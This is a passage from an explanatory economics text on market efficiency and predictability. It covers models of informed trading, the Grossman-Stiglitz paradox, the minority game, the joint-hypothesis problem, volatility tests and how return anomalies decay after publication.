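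Back, Cao and Willard analyzed continuous trading with such signals in 2000. According to Vives, they found that after some point in the day the price would have been more informative with a single insider who had all the information than with several competing ones. Adding competitors therefore doesn't always move information into prices faster. Choi and Larsen recently gave the first proof that Foster and Viswanathan's model has an equilibrium, and showed that it approaches the one found by Back, Cao and Willard as trading becomes more frequent.

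Having many traders can still overcome differences in their information. Lambert and colleagues divided traders into types, with members of a type receiving the same information apart from individual errors. As the number of traders of each type grows without limit, the price comes to reflect everything the traders know between them, except that it may leave out information contained in noise traders' own orders. This happens if noise traders tend to buy when the share is worth less.

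This result requires many traders of every type. Lambert and colleagues also considered a market where many traders have one piece of information and only a few have another. As the larger group grows, the outcome approaches that of a market where the market makers know the common information and the smaller group still trades on the rare information. In the court case, even if thousands of analysts read the company's accounts and the price fully reflected them, the clerk with the draft ruling could still forecast the price.

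Lambert and colleagues let the pattern of information vary freely, requiring only that the traders' combined knowledge determine the share's value. They found that the variance of the price could be anywhere from near zero, with almost none of the information in the price, to near the full variance of the value. So we can't predict how informative a price will be just from knowing that the traders are well informed as a group.

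These models also depend heavily on noise traders, who lose money and never learn. In *Information and Competition with Speculation and Hedging*, Lee and Kyle (2017) replaced them with rational traders who want both to profit from information and to reduce the risk of what they already own. Because each trader considers how their own trades move the price, the market does not become both fully informationally efficient and perfectly competitive, even with infinitely many traders.

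### Why some predictability must remain

Kyle's informed traders learn the share's value for free. If learning it cost $1,000, the table shows that four informed traders would just cover their costs. A fifth would cut the average profit to $745, so only four would pay, and the price would not reflect 20 percent of the variance in the share's value. At a cost of $10, 99 traders would pay, and the price would not reflect 1 percent. At any positive cost, the price must leave out enough information for the traders who do the research to earn back what they spend on it.

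Grossman and Stiglitz made the general argument in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (1980). If the price already reflected everything that research could uncover, traders could learn it from the price without paying for research, so they would all stop paying. The price would then contain no information, and research would be worth paying for again. Grossman and Stiglitz concluded that a market settles at an "equilibrium degree of disequilibrium", in which prices reflect only part of what informed traders know.

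They formalized this with an asset whose payoff is θ + ε. Anyone can learn θ by paying a cost c, but nobody can learn ε in advance. Traders who don't pay still know from experience how prices relate to payoffs, so they use the price to estimate θ. Their estimate is imperfect because the supply of the asset also varies at random, so a high price may reflect either a high θ or a low supply. This random supply plays the same role as noise traders in Kyle's model.

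All traders dislike risk to the same degree, measured by a number a. In equilibrium they must be equally well off whether or not they pay for the information. Leaving interest aside, Grossman and Stiglitz showed that this requires

e^(ac) · √[Var(payoff | θ) / Var(payoff | price)] = 1.

The first factor is greater than 1 and reflects the cost of research, c. The second is less than 1 and compares the uncertainty of a trader who knows θ with that of a trader who knows only the price. If the product is below 1, research is worth more than it costs, so more traders pay for it. Their trading makes the price more informative, which raises the second factor until the product reaches 1. If the product is above 1, traders stop paying and the price becomes less informative.

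Suppose θ and ε each have a variance of 100, and a is 0.0001 per dollar, which describes someone who would pay about $50 to avoid a coin toss that wins or loses $1,000. If research costs $1,000, then ac = 0.1. Squaring the condition shows that the payoff's variance given the price must be e^0.2, or about 1.22, times its variance given θ. A trader who has done the research faces a variance of 100, all from ε, so a trader who knows only the price must face about 122. The extra 22 is uncertainty about θ, so the price leaves out 22 percent of what research could reveal.

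Cutting the cost to $100 reduces this to about 2 percent, as long as some traders still choose not to pay. If the cost is above about $3,470, nobody does the research, so the price reflects none of what it would have found.

The amount of noise doesn't appear in the condition. More noise makes the price harder to read, which makes research more valuable, so more traders pay for it until the price is as informative as before. But if the noise disappears entirely and research is cheap enough to be worth doing when nobody else does it, the market has no equilibrium. The price would reveal even a single informed trader's knowledge to everyone, leaving no reason to pay for research, but if nobody were informed, somebody would want to do the research. Trading dwindles even before the noise disappears, because when prices reveal nearly everything, people hold nearly the same beliefs and have little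 reason to trade.

Grossman and Stiglitz wrote that they wanted to redefine market efficiency, not destroy it. Their argument concerns information that traders must pay to find. Obstacles to correcting errors that traders already know about can leave more predictability in prices. On their account, a claim that a price is unpredictable has to specify which information is used to predict it and how much that information costs to obtain and use. In the market with four informed traders, someone who knows only the order flow can't forecast the next price change. A newcomer who could learn the share's value for $700 would expect to earn $745 by trading on it, while one who had to spend $2,000 would make the same forecast and lose money.

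## The minority game: a model in which adding traders removes predictability

Traders in Kyle's model and in Grossman and Stiglitz's already know the statistical rules of their market and choose the best response to everyone else. The minority game is a model of much simpler traders, who each hold a few arbitrary rules and use whichever has done best so far. With enough of these traders, the public information they react to no longer helps predict the outcome.

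### The El Farol bar

The minority game grew out of the El Farol bar puzzle, which the economist W. Brian Arthur published in 1994. In Galla, Mosetti and Zhang's version, from *Anomalous fluctuations in Minority Games and related multi-agent models of financial markets*, 100 people decide separately each week whether to go to the bar, knowing only past attendance. They enjoy the evening only if no more than 60 come.

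If everyone forecasts that 40 people will come to the bar, all 100 go. If everyone forecasts 80, nobody goes. Any firm forecast that they all share and act on therefore turns out wrong.

In other games, reasoning about other people leads to an answer that everyone can share. *The minority game* (Kets, 2007) gives the example of a contest to guess two thirds of the average guess, with guesses from 0 to 100. Nobody should guess above 67, so nobody should guess above 44, and so on down to zero. At El Farol this reasoning has no end point. Everyone could still forecast an attendance of about 60 if each person went with a probability of roughly 60 percent, but anyone who spotted a pattern in the others' behavior could do better than by choosing at random.

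Arthur therefore assumed that people look for patterns. Each person has several rules for forecasting attendance, such as expecting a crowd after three crowded weeks, and follows the one with the best record.

### The rules of the game

In 1997, the physicists Challet and Zhang simplified the bar problem in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. In their version, each player chooses one of two sides, and the players in the minority win. To model a market, the two sides can be "buy" and "sell".

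1. N agents, an odd number, each receive a few strategies at random. A strategy is a table that lists an action, +1 for buy or −1 for sell, for each of P possible information states.
2. In every round all the agents see the same information state.
3. Each agent looks up that state in whichever of its strategies has the highest score, and takes the action listed there.
4. The sum of all the actions is A. If A is positive, buyers are in the majority and sellers win. If A is negative, buyers win.
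5. Each agent updates the scores of all its strategies, used or not. A strategy that listed action a for this state gains −a·A points.

If 55 agents buy and 46 sell, A is 9. Strategies that recommended selling gain nine points, and those that recommended buying lose nine. If the agents' own payoffs follow the same rule, they lose 55 × 9 − 46 × 9 = 81 points in total, which is A². Challet and Zhang originally gave one point for any correct prediction, but the general results are the same.

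In the original game, the information state is the list of the last M winning sides, so P = 2^M. Andrea Cavagna later replaced this list with a random signal that every agent sees, and the size of the fluctuations in A hardly changed. The signal contains no information about harvests or profits, so any predictable pattern in the game comes from how the agents react to the signal.

### Predictability and the critical ratio

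The two sides are interchangeable, so A averages zero over a long game. It may still have a nonzero average in a particular information state. Physicists measure the predictability of the game by

H = (1/P) · Σ ⟨A|μ⟩²,

where ⟨A|μ⟩ is the average of A in state μ and the sum runs over all P states. If A averages +6 in one state and −6 in the only other, its overall average is zero but H is 36. Anyone who knows the state can forecast which side is likely to win. If A averages zero in both states, H is zero, however widely A swings from round to round. If A moves a price up or down, H = 0 means that the price is a martingale when the information set contains only the current state.

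Savit, Manuca and Riolo found in 1999 that the game's behavior depends on the ratio P/N rather than on P and N separately, according to Yeung and Zhang's *Minority Games* (2008). When each agent has two strategies, H is positive above a critical ratio of about 0.34 and zero below it.

With 64 information states, the critical ratio corresponds to about 190 agents. *From Minority Games to real markets*, by Challet, Chessa and colleagues, gives formulas for H that are exact for very large games. Applying these formulas to 64 states gives the following approximate values.

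| Agents | P/N | H if agents choose between their strategies at random | H after agents learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51 | 1.25 | 25.5 | 9.8 |
| 101 | 0.63 | 50.5 | 6.4 |
| 151 | 0.42 | 75.5 | 1.5 |
| 301 | 0.21 | 150.5 | 0 |

With 101 agents, a forecaster who knows the state can expect one side to outnumber the other by about 2.5 agents, with random swings of about 4 around that. With 301 agents, knowing the state doesn't help at all. If the agents didn't learn, adding more of them would have made the bias larger.

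The critical ratio rises by about 0.5 for each extra strategy per agent. With three strategies each, about 76 agents would be enough to remove the bias from 64 states.

### Why learning removes the bias

Suppose buyers usually outnumber sellers in state 17. Whenever that state comes up, strategies that prescribe selling in it gain points. An agent whose two strategies differ in state 17 is then more likely to use the one that prescribes selling, which reduces the bias. But switching strategies also changes the agent's action in about half of the other states, so its choice depends on the biases in all the states where its strategies differ.

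Challet, Marsili and Zhang, in *Modeling Market Mechanism with Minority Game*, show how these choices add up. Let m(i) be the fraction of rounds in which agent i uses its first strategy minus the fraction in which it uses its second. Let ξ(i,μ) be half the difference between the actions that the two strategies recommend in state μ, which is zero if they agree and +1 or −1 if they don't. The average outcome in state μ is a fixed part Ω(μ), from strategies that agree, plus an adjustable part:

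⟨A|μ⟩ = Ω(μ) + Σ ξ(i,μ)·m(i), summed over all agents.

Each round, the first strategy's lead in points over the second changes on average by

v(i) = −(2/P) · Σ ξ(i,μ)·⟨A|μ⟩, summed over all states.

This is exactly −∂H/∂m(i), the rate at which H falls as m(i) rises. If using the first strategy more would reduce H, that strategy gains points relative to the second, and the agent uses it more. No agent knows H, but each adjusts its behavior in the direction that lowers it. H can rise temporarily, but the game settles where H is as low as the agents' strategies allow.

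The number of agents matters because H is zero only if the average outcome is zero in each of the P states, which gives P conditions to meet. Galla and De Martino (2007), in *On the transition to efficiency in Minority Games*, compare P with the number of agents who can still adjust. Some agents end up always using the same strategy because it stays ahead of their others, so only agents who keep switching can help to meet the conditions. At the critical ratio, the number of switching agents equals the number of states, so with 64 states and 190 agents, 64 agents switch and 126 don't.

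The argument also relies on a mistake the agents make. Suppose 51 agents buy and 50 sell. Each buyer gives points to its strategies that recommended selling, but if one buyer had sold instead, sellers would have been in the majority and lost. Strategies therefore look better when an agent isn't using them, which keeps agents switching. Kets reports that agents who allow for their own effect on the outcome settle into a nearly even split, where nobody gains by changing sides. When all the agents allow for their own effect, H stays above zero at every ratio, so the outcome is more predictable even though the agents waste less.

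### Producers, opposite strategies and mixed populations

Some traders have reasons other than speculation, such as a company that needs foreign currency to pay its suppliers. Challet, Marsili and Zhang represent them as producers, agents who have only one strategy and so always act the same way in a given state. This adds bias, which the adaptive agents, called speculators, remove. By the formulas used for the table, 301 speculators facing 64 states can cancel the bias of about 160 producers. With more producers than that, H is positive.

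In one simulation, Challet and colleagues gradually added producers to a game with 641 speculators and 256 states. Producers broke even on average as long as the speculators could remove all the bias, and lost once the speculators could not. The speculators did better the more producers there were. Noise traders add to the fluctuations in A but not to H, because their actions don't depend on the state.

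Challet and colleagues also varied how often an agent's two strategies agree. Independent strategies agree in half the states. If an agent's strategies are always opposite, it can change its action in any state, and H is zero at every ratio. As the strategies agree more often, the fixed bias grows and the agent can respond to it in fewer states. If they always agree, the agent is a producer. This correlation between one agent's strategies is separate from how similar different agents are.

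Galla and De Martino mixed agents who use the standard learning rule with agents who use other rules. They call the standard rule "optimal" because it leads to H = 0, not because it earns the most. In one version, the other agents count their own action up to twice when they update their scores. In another, modeled on El Farol, agents differ in how large a crowd they will tolerate. In both versions, a critical ratio exists as long as a fixed fraction of the population, however small, uses the standard rule. The smaller that fraction is, the more agents the game needs to reach zero predictability.

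The result has an exception. If some agents correctly subtract their own effect on the outcome, the game first goes through a different kind of transition, which appears to keep H from reaching zero.

Trading fees also preserve predictability, as in Fama's example of a pattern too small to trade on. Galla, Mosetti and Zhang describe a version in which speculators can sit out a round and must pay a fee to trade. If the fee applies to all speculators, H is positive at every ratio. At ratios where H would be zero without the fee, H is proportional to the square of the fee when the fee is small, so halving the fee cuts H to a quarter. Galla and De Martino found that H can still reach zero if a fixed fraction of the speculators trade without a fee.

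Some information states may also occur more often than others. Marsili and Piai, in *Colored minority games*, found that above the critical ratio, the typical bias in a state is proportional to 1/(1 + τχ), where τ is the state's frequency relative to the average and χ is a number that grows without limit as the game approaches the critical ratio. If χ is 3, a state that occurs a tenth as often as average has about three times the bias of an average state, because agents have had less practice with it.

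Marsili and Piai looked for this effect in five-minute changes in the dollar-German mark exchange rate in 1993. They defined 16 states by the directions of the last four changes. They called the evidence "very weak" and could not rule out that the bias was zero in every state.

### Unforecastable outcomes can be wasteful

H measures only the average outcome in each state. A second quantity, σ², is the average of A². It measures how unevenly the agents divide and equals their total loss per round. If every agent chose a side by tossing a coin, σ²/N would be 1.

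While the outcome is still forecastable, adding agents improves coordination. With 64 states, σ²/N falls from about 0.41 with 51 agents to 0.22 with 101 and 0.14 with 151, reaching a minimum of about 0.11 near the critical ratio. Selfish agents therefore divide more evenly than they would by tossing coins, without agreeing to cooperate.

When more agents join, σ²/N rises again, and if all scores start at zero it soon exceeds 1. With 301 agents and only 64 states, many agents have similar strategies. If selling wins in state 17, they all learn to sell in that state. The next time it occurs they sell together, so buying wins, and they all learn to buy instead.

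For example, suppose 201 agents buy and 100 sell the first time each state occurs, and these numbers swap each time the state recurs. The average outcome in every state is zero, so H is zero. But A is always 101 or −101, so σ²/N is about 34, far worse than if the agents tossed coins. Yeung and Zhang report that σ² grows roughly with the square of the number of agents in this crowded phase, so the gap between the two sides grows roughly in proportion to the population.

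In the crowded phase, agents are less likely to move together if they start with a strong preference for one of their strategies, or choose between strategies partly at random. This lowers σ², so less is wasted. H is zero either way, so the outcome can be unpredictable whether agents coordinate well or badly.

Challet and Zhang saw an extreme case of crowding when they repeatedly replaced the worst agent with a copy of the best one. Eventually all the agents had the same strategies, and the waste was "tremendous". When they let copies differ slightly from the original, fluctuations fell instead.

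### What the model leaves out

The agents can only choose among the strategy tables they received at the start, while human traders and LLM agents can invent new strategies. *Evolution in Minority Games I* reports that results change substantially when strategies can change during the game. Kets notes that even in the basic game, an agent would gain by having more strategies than the others.

H also measures only how predictable the outcome is from the information states that the agents use. In the crowded phase, the winning side tends to alternate each time a state recurs, so an observer who remembers which side won last time can forecast which will win next. Challet and colleagues found that an agent who remembers one more past outcome than everyone else has an "enormous advantage" in this phase. In the forecastable phase, the longer memory is a handicap.

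The basic game has no prices. Researchers have added them by making the logarithm of the price move in proportion to A, and have also let agents grow richer or poorer. In *From Minority Games to real markets*, Challet and colleagues found that, near the critical ratio, such versions produce occasional very large price changes and long spells of high volatility like those in real markets. They suggest that real markets operate close to that ratio because profitable patterns attract traders until the patterns are barely detectable. This explanation resembles Grossman and Stiglitz's equilibrium, but it is a conjecture based on statistical similarities between the model and real markets.

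Adding prices also raises doubts about the minority rule. A trader who buys makes a profit only by selling later at a higher price, so it helps to buy just before others do. Galla and colleagues describe a variant, the dollar game, that rewards an agent's action according to the next round's A. Agents in this game do better with the majority more often than with the minority, and the game produces episodes that resemble bubbles. A shared forecast that the price will rise can then come true because people act on it, which is the opposite of what happens at El Farol.

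## Why market efficiency cannot be tested on its own

In the minority game, any bias in the outcome is an opportunity the agents haven't yet used up. Forecastable returns in real markets are harder to interpret. If some shares reliably earn more than others, traders may be overlooking a pricing error or collecting a fair reward for taking a risk, and the price records can look the same in both cases.

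### Two hypotheses in every test

Fama (1970), in *Efficient Capital Markets*, conceded that his definition of an efficient market was too general to test. A researcher must first specify the return that investors would require if they used all the available information. If r(t+1) is the return they actually receive, the abnormal return is

z(t+1) = r(t+1) − E[r(t+1) | Ω(t)],

where the last term is the required return. In an efficient market, nothing in the information set Ω(t) helps to forecast z. But nobody can look up the required return, so researchers have to take it from a model.

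The textbook chapter *Perfect and Efficient Markets, and Classical and Behavioral Finance* gives the example of a share that costs $50 and, according to some model, should return 10 percent a year, so its price next year should average $55. Suppose a researcher shows from public information that the true average is $60, a return of 20 percent. Traders may have ignored the information, or they may have wanted 20 percent because the share has a risk that the model leaves out.

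Fama (1991), in *Efficient Capital Markets: II*, called this the joint-hypothesis problem and concluded that market efficiency "per se is not testable." The problem also affects tests of models of required returns, because a correct model will seem to fail if prices are wrong. Fama still thought the research worthwhile. He wrote that economists largely agreed on how returns behave, even when they disagreed about what this implied for efficiency.

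In 1977, Richard Roll raised a further difficulty with the capital asset pricing model (CAPM), a standard model of required returns. In the CAPM, an asset's risk premium depends on how strongly its return moves with the return on all wealth. Nobody can observe that return, because all wealth includes houses, precious metals and stamp collections. Roll also pointed out that the CAPM equation holds automatically if researchers replace "all wealth" with any portfolio whose average return no other portfolio can match at lower risk. Past data always contain such a portfolio, so researchers can always construct a model that fits past returns perfectly.

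### How a forecastable gain can be rational

Samuelson took the required return as given. In 1973, LeRoy derived it from the choices of investors who dislike risk and can hold either shares or a safe asset, and found that prices would generally no longer be martingales. Lucas reached the same conclusion by a different method in 1978 and credited LeRoy.

Economists now use a more general pricing equation:

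p(t) = E[m(t+1)·x(t+1) | Ω(t)].

Here x(t+1) is what the asset will be worth next period, including any dividend, and m(t+1) is the stochastic discount factor, which measures how much investors value an extra dollar next period. It is higher in bad times, when investors are poorer. In Lucas's model, m(t+1) = β·u′(c(t+1))/u′(c(t)), where c is consumption, u′ is the benefit of consuming one more unit, and β is a number below 1 that reflects impatience.

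Suppose next year will bring either good or bad times, with even odds, and the interest rate is zero. A contract that pays $1 only in good times costs 40 cents today, and one that pays $1 only in bad times costs 60 cents. These two prices are called state prices. An asset that pays $120 in good times and $80 in bad times must then cost 0.4 × $120 + 0.6 × $80 = $96. Dividing each state price by the state's probability of ½ gives a discount factor of 0.8 in good times and 1.2 in bad times, and the pricing equation gives the same $96.

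| Asset | Payoff in good times | Payoff in bad times | Average payoff | Price | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share | $120 | $80 | $100 | $96 | $4 |
| Insurance | $80 | $120 | $100 | $104 | −$4 |
| Both together | $200 | $200 | $200 | $200 | $0 |

The foreseeable $4 gain on the share is a risk premium, which compensates the buyer for the risk of losing $16 in bad times, when money is most valuable. Investors accept an average loss on the insurance because, like house insurance, it pays out when they most need the money. Owning both the share and the insurance removes the gain along with the risk, so traders have no arbitrage that would push the share's price up to $100.

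Suppose instead investors don't mind risk but wrongly believe that good times have only a 40 percent chance. They value the share at 0.4 × $120 + 0.6 × $80, which is again $96, and the insurance at $104. These prices come from a mistake, so the market is inefficient, but every price is the same as in the efficient market. Cochrane and Moskowitz explain that prices always combine probabilities with discount factors, so nobody can infer anything about one without assuming something about the other.

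Lucas also showed how rational prices can rise and fall predictably over time. In one of his examples, people live on output that they can't store, and the only asset is a claim to future output. Suppose output averages 100 a year and this year's output doesn't affect next year's. If u′(c) = 1/c and β is 0.95, the asset always costs 19 times the current year's output.

After a good year with output of 110, the asset costs 2,090. Next year it should pay 100 and be worth 1,900 on average, so buyers expect to lose about 4 percent. After a bad year with output of 90, it costs 1,710 and buyers expect to gain 17 percent. Everyone understands this, but in a good year people want to save some of their windfall, and they bid up the asset's price because buying it is the only way to save. Lucas concluded that testing whether prices are martingales does not by itself settle whether a market is efficient.

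### Why daily prices still look like martingales

Daily prices come close to being martingales, even though rational prices needn't be. Sims (1980) explained why in *Martingale-Like Behavior of Prices*, showing that if trading has no frictions, such as fees or monopoly power, prices approximate a martingale as closely as one likes over short enough intervals. Investors' expected return over an interval is roughly proportional to its length, so variation in expected returns contributes variance proportional to the length squared, while news contributes variance proportional to the length. As the interval shrinks, nearly all of the variance therefore comes from news.

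Goyal and Welch (2006) calculated the equity premium, the return on American shares minus the return on safe short-term lending, for 1872 to 2005. It averaged 4.85 percent a year, with a standard deviation of 17.79 percentage points. If the required return changes slowly, with a standard deviation of 4 points, its variation accounts for about 5 percent of the variance of yearly returns but only 0.02 percent of the variance of daily returns. If it barely changes within four years, its variation accounts for about 20 percent of the variance of four-year returns.

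Sims found a similar contrast in American data from 1949 to 1979. Past share prices cut the typical error in one-month-ahead forecasts of the three-month Treasury bill rate by only about 5 percent, but their estimated effect on the rate grew large over longer horizons. He warned against using short-run tests to justify long-run forecasts that assume no change. He noted that any smooth weighted average of expected future quantities behaves like a martingale over short intervals, even if the weights are wrong, so passing a short-run test is only weak evidence of rational pricing.

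### Dividend yields and later returns

Tests of returns over several years have therefore been central to the dispute. A common predictor is the dividend yield, a year's dividends divided by the share price. According to Fama, he and Kenneth French found that it explained around 25 percent of the variance of two- to four-year returns on New York shares, but only a small part of the variance of monthly returns. Returns were higher on average after yields had been high, when prices were low relative to dividends.

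Suppose a share will pay $5 next year, its dividend will grow by 2 percent a year forever, and investors require a return of 7 percent. The share is worth $5/(0.07 − 0.02) = $100. If investors become less worried about risk and require only 6 percent, the price rises to $5/(0.06 − 0.02) = $125. The price also rises to $125 if they still require 7 percent but wrongly expect dividends to grow by 3 percent a year. In both cases the dividend yield falls from 5 to 4 percent and later returns are lower on average.

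Fama leaned towards the explanation based on required returns. He and French had found that dividend yields forecast returns on corporate bonds as well as shares, and that the forecasts varied more for riskier assets. Expected returns were high after poor economic times, when people might well dislike risk more or be reluctant to save. The forecasts were also rarely negative, although they might have been if investors were holding shares in a bubble that was about to burst.

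Fama acknowledged that none of this would convince a determined believer in bubbles. Such a believer could argue that optimism spreads from shares to bonds and follows the business cycle, and that shares normally earn so much that even an overpriced market might have a low but positive expected return. A defender of efficiency could also explain forecasts of negative returns, since asset-pricing models don't require expected returns to be positive.

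### Do prices move too much?

In *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, Shiller (1981) compared share prices with the dividends companies later paid. For each year from 1871 to 1979, he calculated p*, the value an American share index would have had if investors had known all later dividends and discounted them at a constant rate. He adjusted prices and dividends for inflation and long-run growth, and had to assume a value for dividends after 1979.

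If the actual price p is the best forecast of p*, then p* = p + u, where u is the forecast error. The error must be uncorrelated with the forecast, since otherwise investors could use the correlation to improve the forecast. The variances therefore add up:

Var(p*) = Var(p) + Var(u).

A variance can't be negative, so p should vary no more than p*. In the court case from the opening section, the share will end up worth $120 or $80, so its final value has a standard deviation of $20. If a hearing moves the price to $108 or $92, the price has a standard deviation of only $8.

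Shiller instead found that the actual index swung widely while p* was smooth. Even in the Great Depression, dividends were well below their long-run path in only four years, by 10 to 25 percent, so he argued that later dividends could not justify the crash of 1929 to 1932. Anghel and Caraiani, in *Stock Prices Still Move Too Much For Dividends But Less So*, closely replicated his result and found that the excess volatility was smaller but still strong between 1963 and 2018.

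The calculation assumes a constant discount rate, but as the $125 share shows, a drop of one percentage point in the required return can raise a price by 25% without any news about dividends. Fama therefore regarded volatility tests as another way of showing that expected returns vary, and thought they had no bearing on whether the variation is rational. In *Speculative Asset Prices*, Shiller (2014) gives more weight to psychological and social influences, including some that spread like epidemics.

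Other tests looked for pricing errors that later reverse. French and Roll examined why prices vary far more per hour when the New York market is open than when it is closed. One possible cause was noise trading, which should push prices away from value temporarily. According to Fama, French and Roll estimated that such temporary movements made up at most about 12 percent of the daily variance of an average share, or about 4 percent after correcting for price changes that only reflect the gap between buying and selling prices.

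French and Roll followed returns for no more than six months, so they could have missed the slow errors that Summers described. Those errors should make returns over several years tend to reverse. Fama and French found such reversals in three- to five-year returns from 1926 to 1985, but the evidence disappeared when they left out the years before 1941.

### Forecasts that investors could have used

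An investor could have used a relationship found in old data only if it was visible at the time. Researchers check this with an out-of-sample test, in which they forecast each year's return using only earlier data. They then compare the errors with those from predicting the average of past returns each year.

Goyal and Welch found in *Predicting the Equity Premium With Dividend Ratios* that dividend ratios failed this test. The ratios had seemed to work when researchers fitted them to the whole record up to 1990, but any remaining forecasting power came from only two years, 1974 and 1975. By 2000, the relationship had disappeared even in the full record.

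*A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction* (Goyal, Welch and Zafirov, 2024) tested 29 newer forecasting variables and 17 older ones on data through 2021. More than a third of the newer variables no longer worked even in the full record, and half of the rest did poorly out of sample. A few still did reasonably well on both tests.

Longer records give stronger evidence that dividend yields predict returns. A 2017 study by Golez and Koudijs, summarized in LeCompte's *Long-run Predictive Power of Stock Market Dividend Yield*, combined Dutch, British and American data from 1629 to 2015. They found that dividend yields predicted returns over horizons of one year and longer, including out of sample.

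These results can be reconciled with Shiller's. If prices are high relative to dividends, dividends must grow faster, returns must be lower, or prices must stay high relative to dividends. Goyal and Welch attribute much of the weak forecasting record to dividend ratios taking longer to return to normal. Expected returns could therefore vary enough to move prices a great deal while giving investors little help in deciding when to buy or sell. Such a weak forecast is poor evidence that investors missed an opportunity, but it doesn't show that prices were right.

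### Ways around the problem

One approach is to ask how large a risk premium could plausibly be. Cochrane and Moskowitz say that anyone who calls a pattern irrational should at least specify which models they find plausible and check that those models can't produce a large enough premium. The pricing equation helps, because it limits how much a strategy can earn for its risk. If R is the profit on an investment made entirely with borrowed money, the equation implies that

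E[R]/σ(R) ≤ σ(m)/E[m],

where σ is the standard deviation. An investor who borrows $96 to buy the share in the example gains $4 on average, with a standard deviation of $20. This ratio of 0.2 exactly matches the discount factor's standard deviation of 0.2 and mean of 1.

The average equity premium from 1872 to 2005 was about 0.27 times its standard deviation, so the discount factor's standard deviation must have been at least 27 percent of its mean. If u′(c) = 1/c, consumption would have to swing by roughly a quarter in a typical year, far more than a country's consumption normally does. Economists can instead assume that people dislike risk more, but then they also have to accept larger premiums as plausible.

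A ratio of 3 would be much harder to justify. It could arise, for example, if an extra dollar were worth ten times its average value in one year out of ten and nothing in the other nine. The measured ratio could also be misleading, because a strategy that gains steadily but has a 2 percent chance each year of losing everything will show no loss in about four out of five ten-year records.

Researchers need to know much less about required returns when they study short periods. Even a required return of 20 percent a year is less than a tenth of a percent a day, so a reliable gain of 1 percent on the day after a certain kind of announcement would be hard to explain as a risk premium. Fama thought the most direct evidence on efficiency came from studies of how prices respond to announcements, and he found that evidence mostly favorable. But these studies can't show whether the price was right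 before the announcement.

Required returns are much harder to estimate over long periods. Even with 134 years of data, the average equity premium has a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points. A one-point error in the required return is too small to detect in that record, but it was enough to change the price of the $100 share by one-quarter.

Researchers can avoid estimating a risk premium by comparing two assets with identical payoffs. If both pay $120 in good times and $80 in bad times, they should have the same price whatever the state prices are. If their prices differ, at least one is wrong, unless trading costs or restrictions explain the gap, and such gaps do occur. Equal prices are less informative, because both assets could be overpriced by 50%.

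Contracts with a known payoff and end date let researchers compare prices with outcomes. Suppose many contracts each pay $1 if a particular team wins a match. About 70 percent of those that cost 70 cents should pay out. Match results have little to do with whether investors are rich or poor, so risk premiums should be small. A researcher would need roughly 900 independent contracts to tell a true rate of 70 percent from one of 67 percent.

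The same comparison can be misleading for events that affect the whole economy. In the two-state example, a contract that pays $1 in bad times costs 60 cents but pays out only half the time, and nobody has made a mistake. Even when prices match the frequencies, they may not reflect all the available information. Among teams whose contracts cost 70 cents, home teams might win 80 percent of the time and away teams 60 percent. The overall rate could still be 70 percent, but anyone who knew where a match was being played could profit.

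In a laboratory, the experimenter sets the payoffs and knows the true probabilities. Suppose an asset pays $0 or $2 with equal probability in each of ten rounds and is worthless afterwards. Before the first round, its expected total payout is $10 and the maximum is $20. A price of $8 could reflect buyers' dislike of risk, but at any price above $20, a buyer who keeps the asset to the end is certain to lose money.

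The experimenter can also give some traders extra information and see whether the price comes to reflect it. These experiments can reveal pricing errors that researchers could never prove in a stock market. But a small group trading for an hour may behave differently from experienced professionals with large sums at stake, so economists can't assume that errors of the same size survive in large markets.

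## What happens to return patterns after publication

Publication offers another way to tell pricing errors from rewards for risk. Suppose a journal article shows that a certain kind of share has earned unusually high returns. If investors had overlooked these shares, readers will buy them and the advantage should shrink. If the high return compensates for a risk they dislike, investors have no reason to act on the article, as John Cochrane argued in 1999. If the researchers found the pattern by chance, it should vanish as soon as their data end, before anyone has read about it.

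Economists use "anomaly" to mean a pattern in returns that a standard model of risk doesn't explain. Finance journals reported more than 200 anomalies between 1973 and 2016, enough to measure what happened to them on average after publication.

### Ninety-seven patterns in three periods

The standard comparison, *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?* (McLean and Pontiff, 2016), covers 97 predictors from 80 studies. A predictor is a fact about a company or its shares, such as how fast its assets have grown, that helps forecast which shares will do better than others over the next month.

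For most of the predictors, McLean and Pontiff ranked American shares each month and calculated the long-short return, which is the return from buying the most promising fifth and selling short the least promising fifth. Movements of the whole market largely cancel out because they affect both groups.

They then split each predictor's history at the end of the original study's data and again at the publication month on the journal's cover.

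| Period | Average length | Average return per month | Estimated fall from the original study | A pattern that began at 1.00% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | 323 months | 0.582% | – | 1.00% |
| Between the study's data and publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% | 0.74% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% | 0.42% |

The simple averages imply falls of 31 and 55 percent. McLean and Pontiff's estimates differ slightly because they come from a regression that compares each predictor with its own earlier record.

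The last column applies the estimates to a pattern that earned $1.00 a month in the original data on $100 of shares bought and $100 sold short. It earns 74 cents a month between the end of that data and publication, and 42 cents afterwards. Luck could explain the first 26 cents of the fall, since a lucky streak in the original data wouldn't affect later months. But the effect of luck should be gone by publication, so McLean and Pontiff attribute the other 32 cents to investors who learned of the pattern from the research and traded on it. They consider this a lower bound on the effect of such trading, because some investors read drafts and may have started trading before publication.

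McLean and Pontiff could confidently reject both the idea that returns don't fall after publication and that they fall to zero. The exact percentages are less certain. Their earlier draft (2013) used 82 predictors and estimated falls of only about 10 and 35 percent.

The decline was also gradual. In the first year after the original data ended, returns were about as high as in the study, which is hard to explain if the pattern was only luck. Monthly returns then fell to more than 0.2 percentage points below the study's level and stayed there until two years after publication. The shortfall was just over 0.4 points in the third and fourth years after publication, and averaged 0.34 from the sixth year onward. The figures for single years are imprecise.

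### Signs that traders responded

If investors trade on published research, their trades should show up in records other than prices. McLean and Pontiff looked at short interest, the percentage of a company's shares that are sold short. In the original samples, short interest was 0.14 percentage points higher for stocks with low predicted returns than for stocks with high predicted returns. The gap grew to about 0.31 points in the period between the end of the sample and publication, and to 0.46 points after publication. Short sellers therefore seem to have known something about these patterns before publication and to have traded on them more afterwards.

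Published patterns also began to move together. Before publication, a pattern's return tended to rise by about 0.75 percent when the average return on other unpublished patterns rose by 1 percent, and it was unrelated to the returns on published ones. After publication, its link with unpublished patterns almost disappeared, and it moved by about 0.64 percent for each 1 percent move in the published ones. We would expect this if the same investors traded on many published patterns at once.

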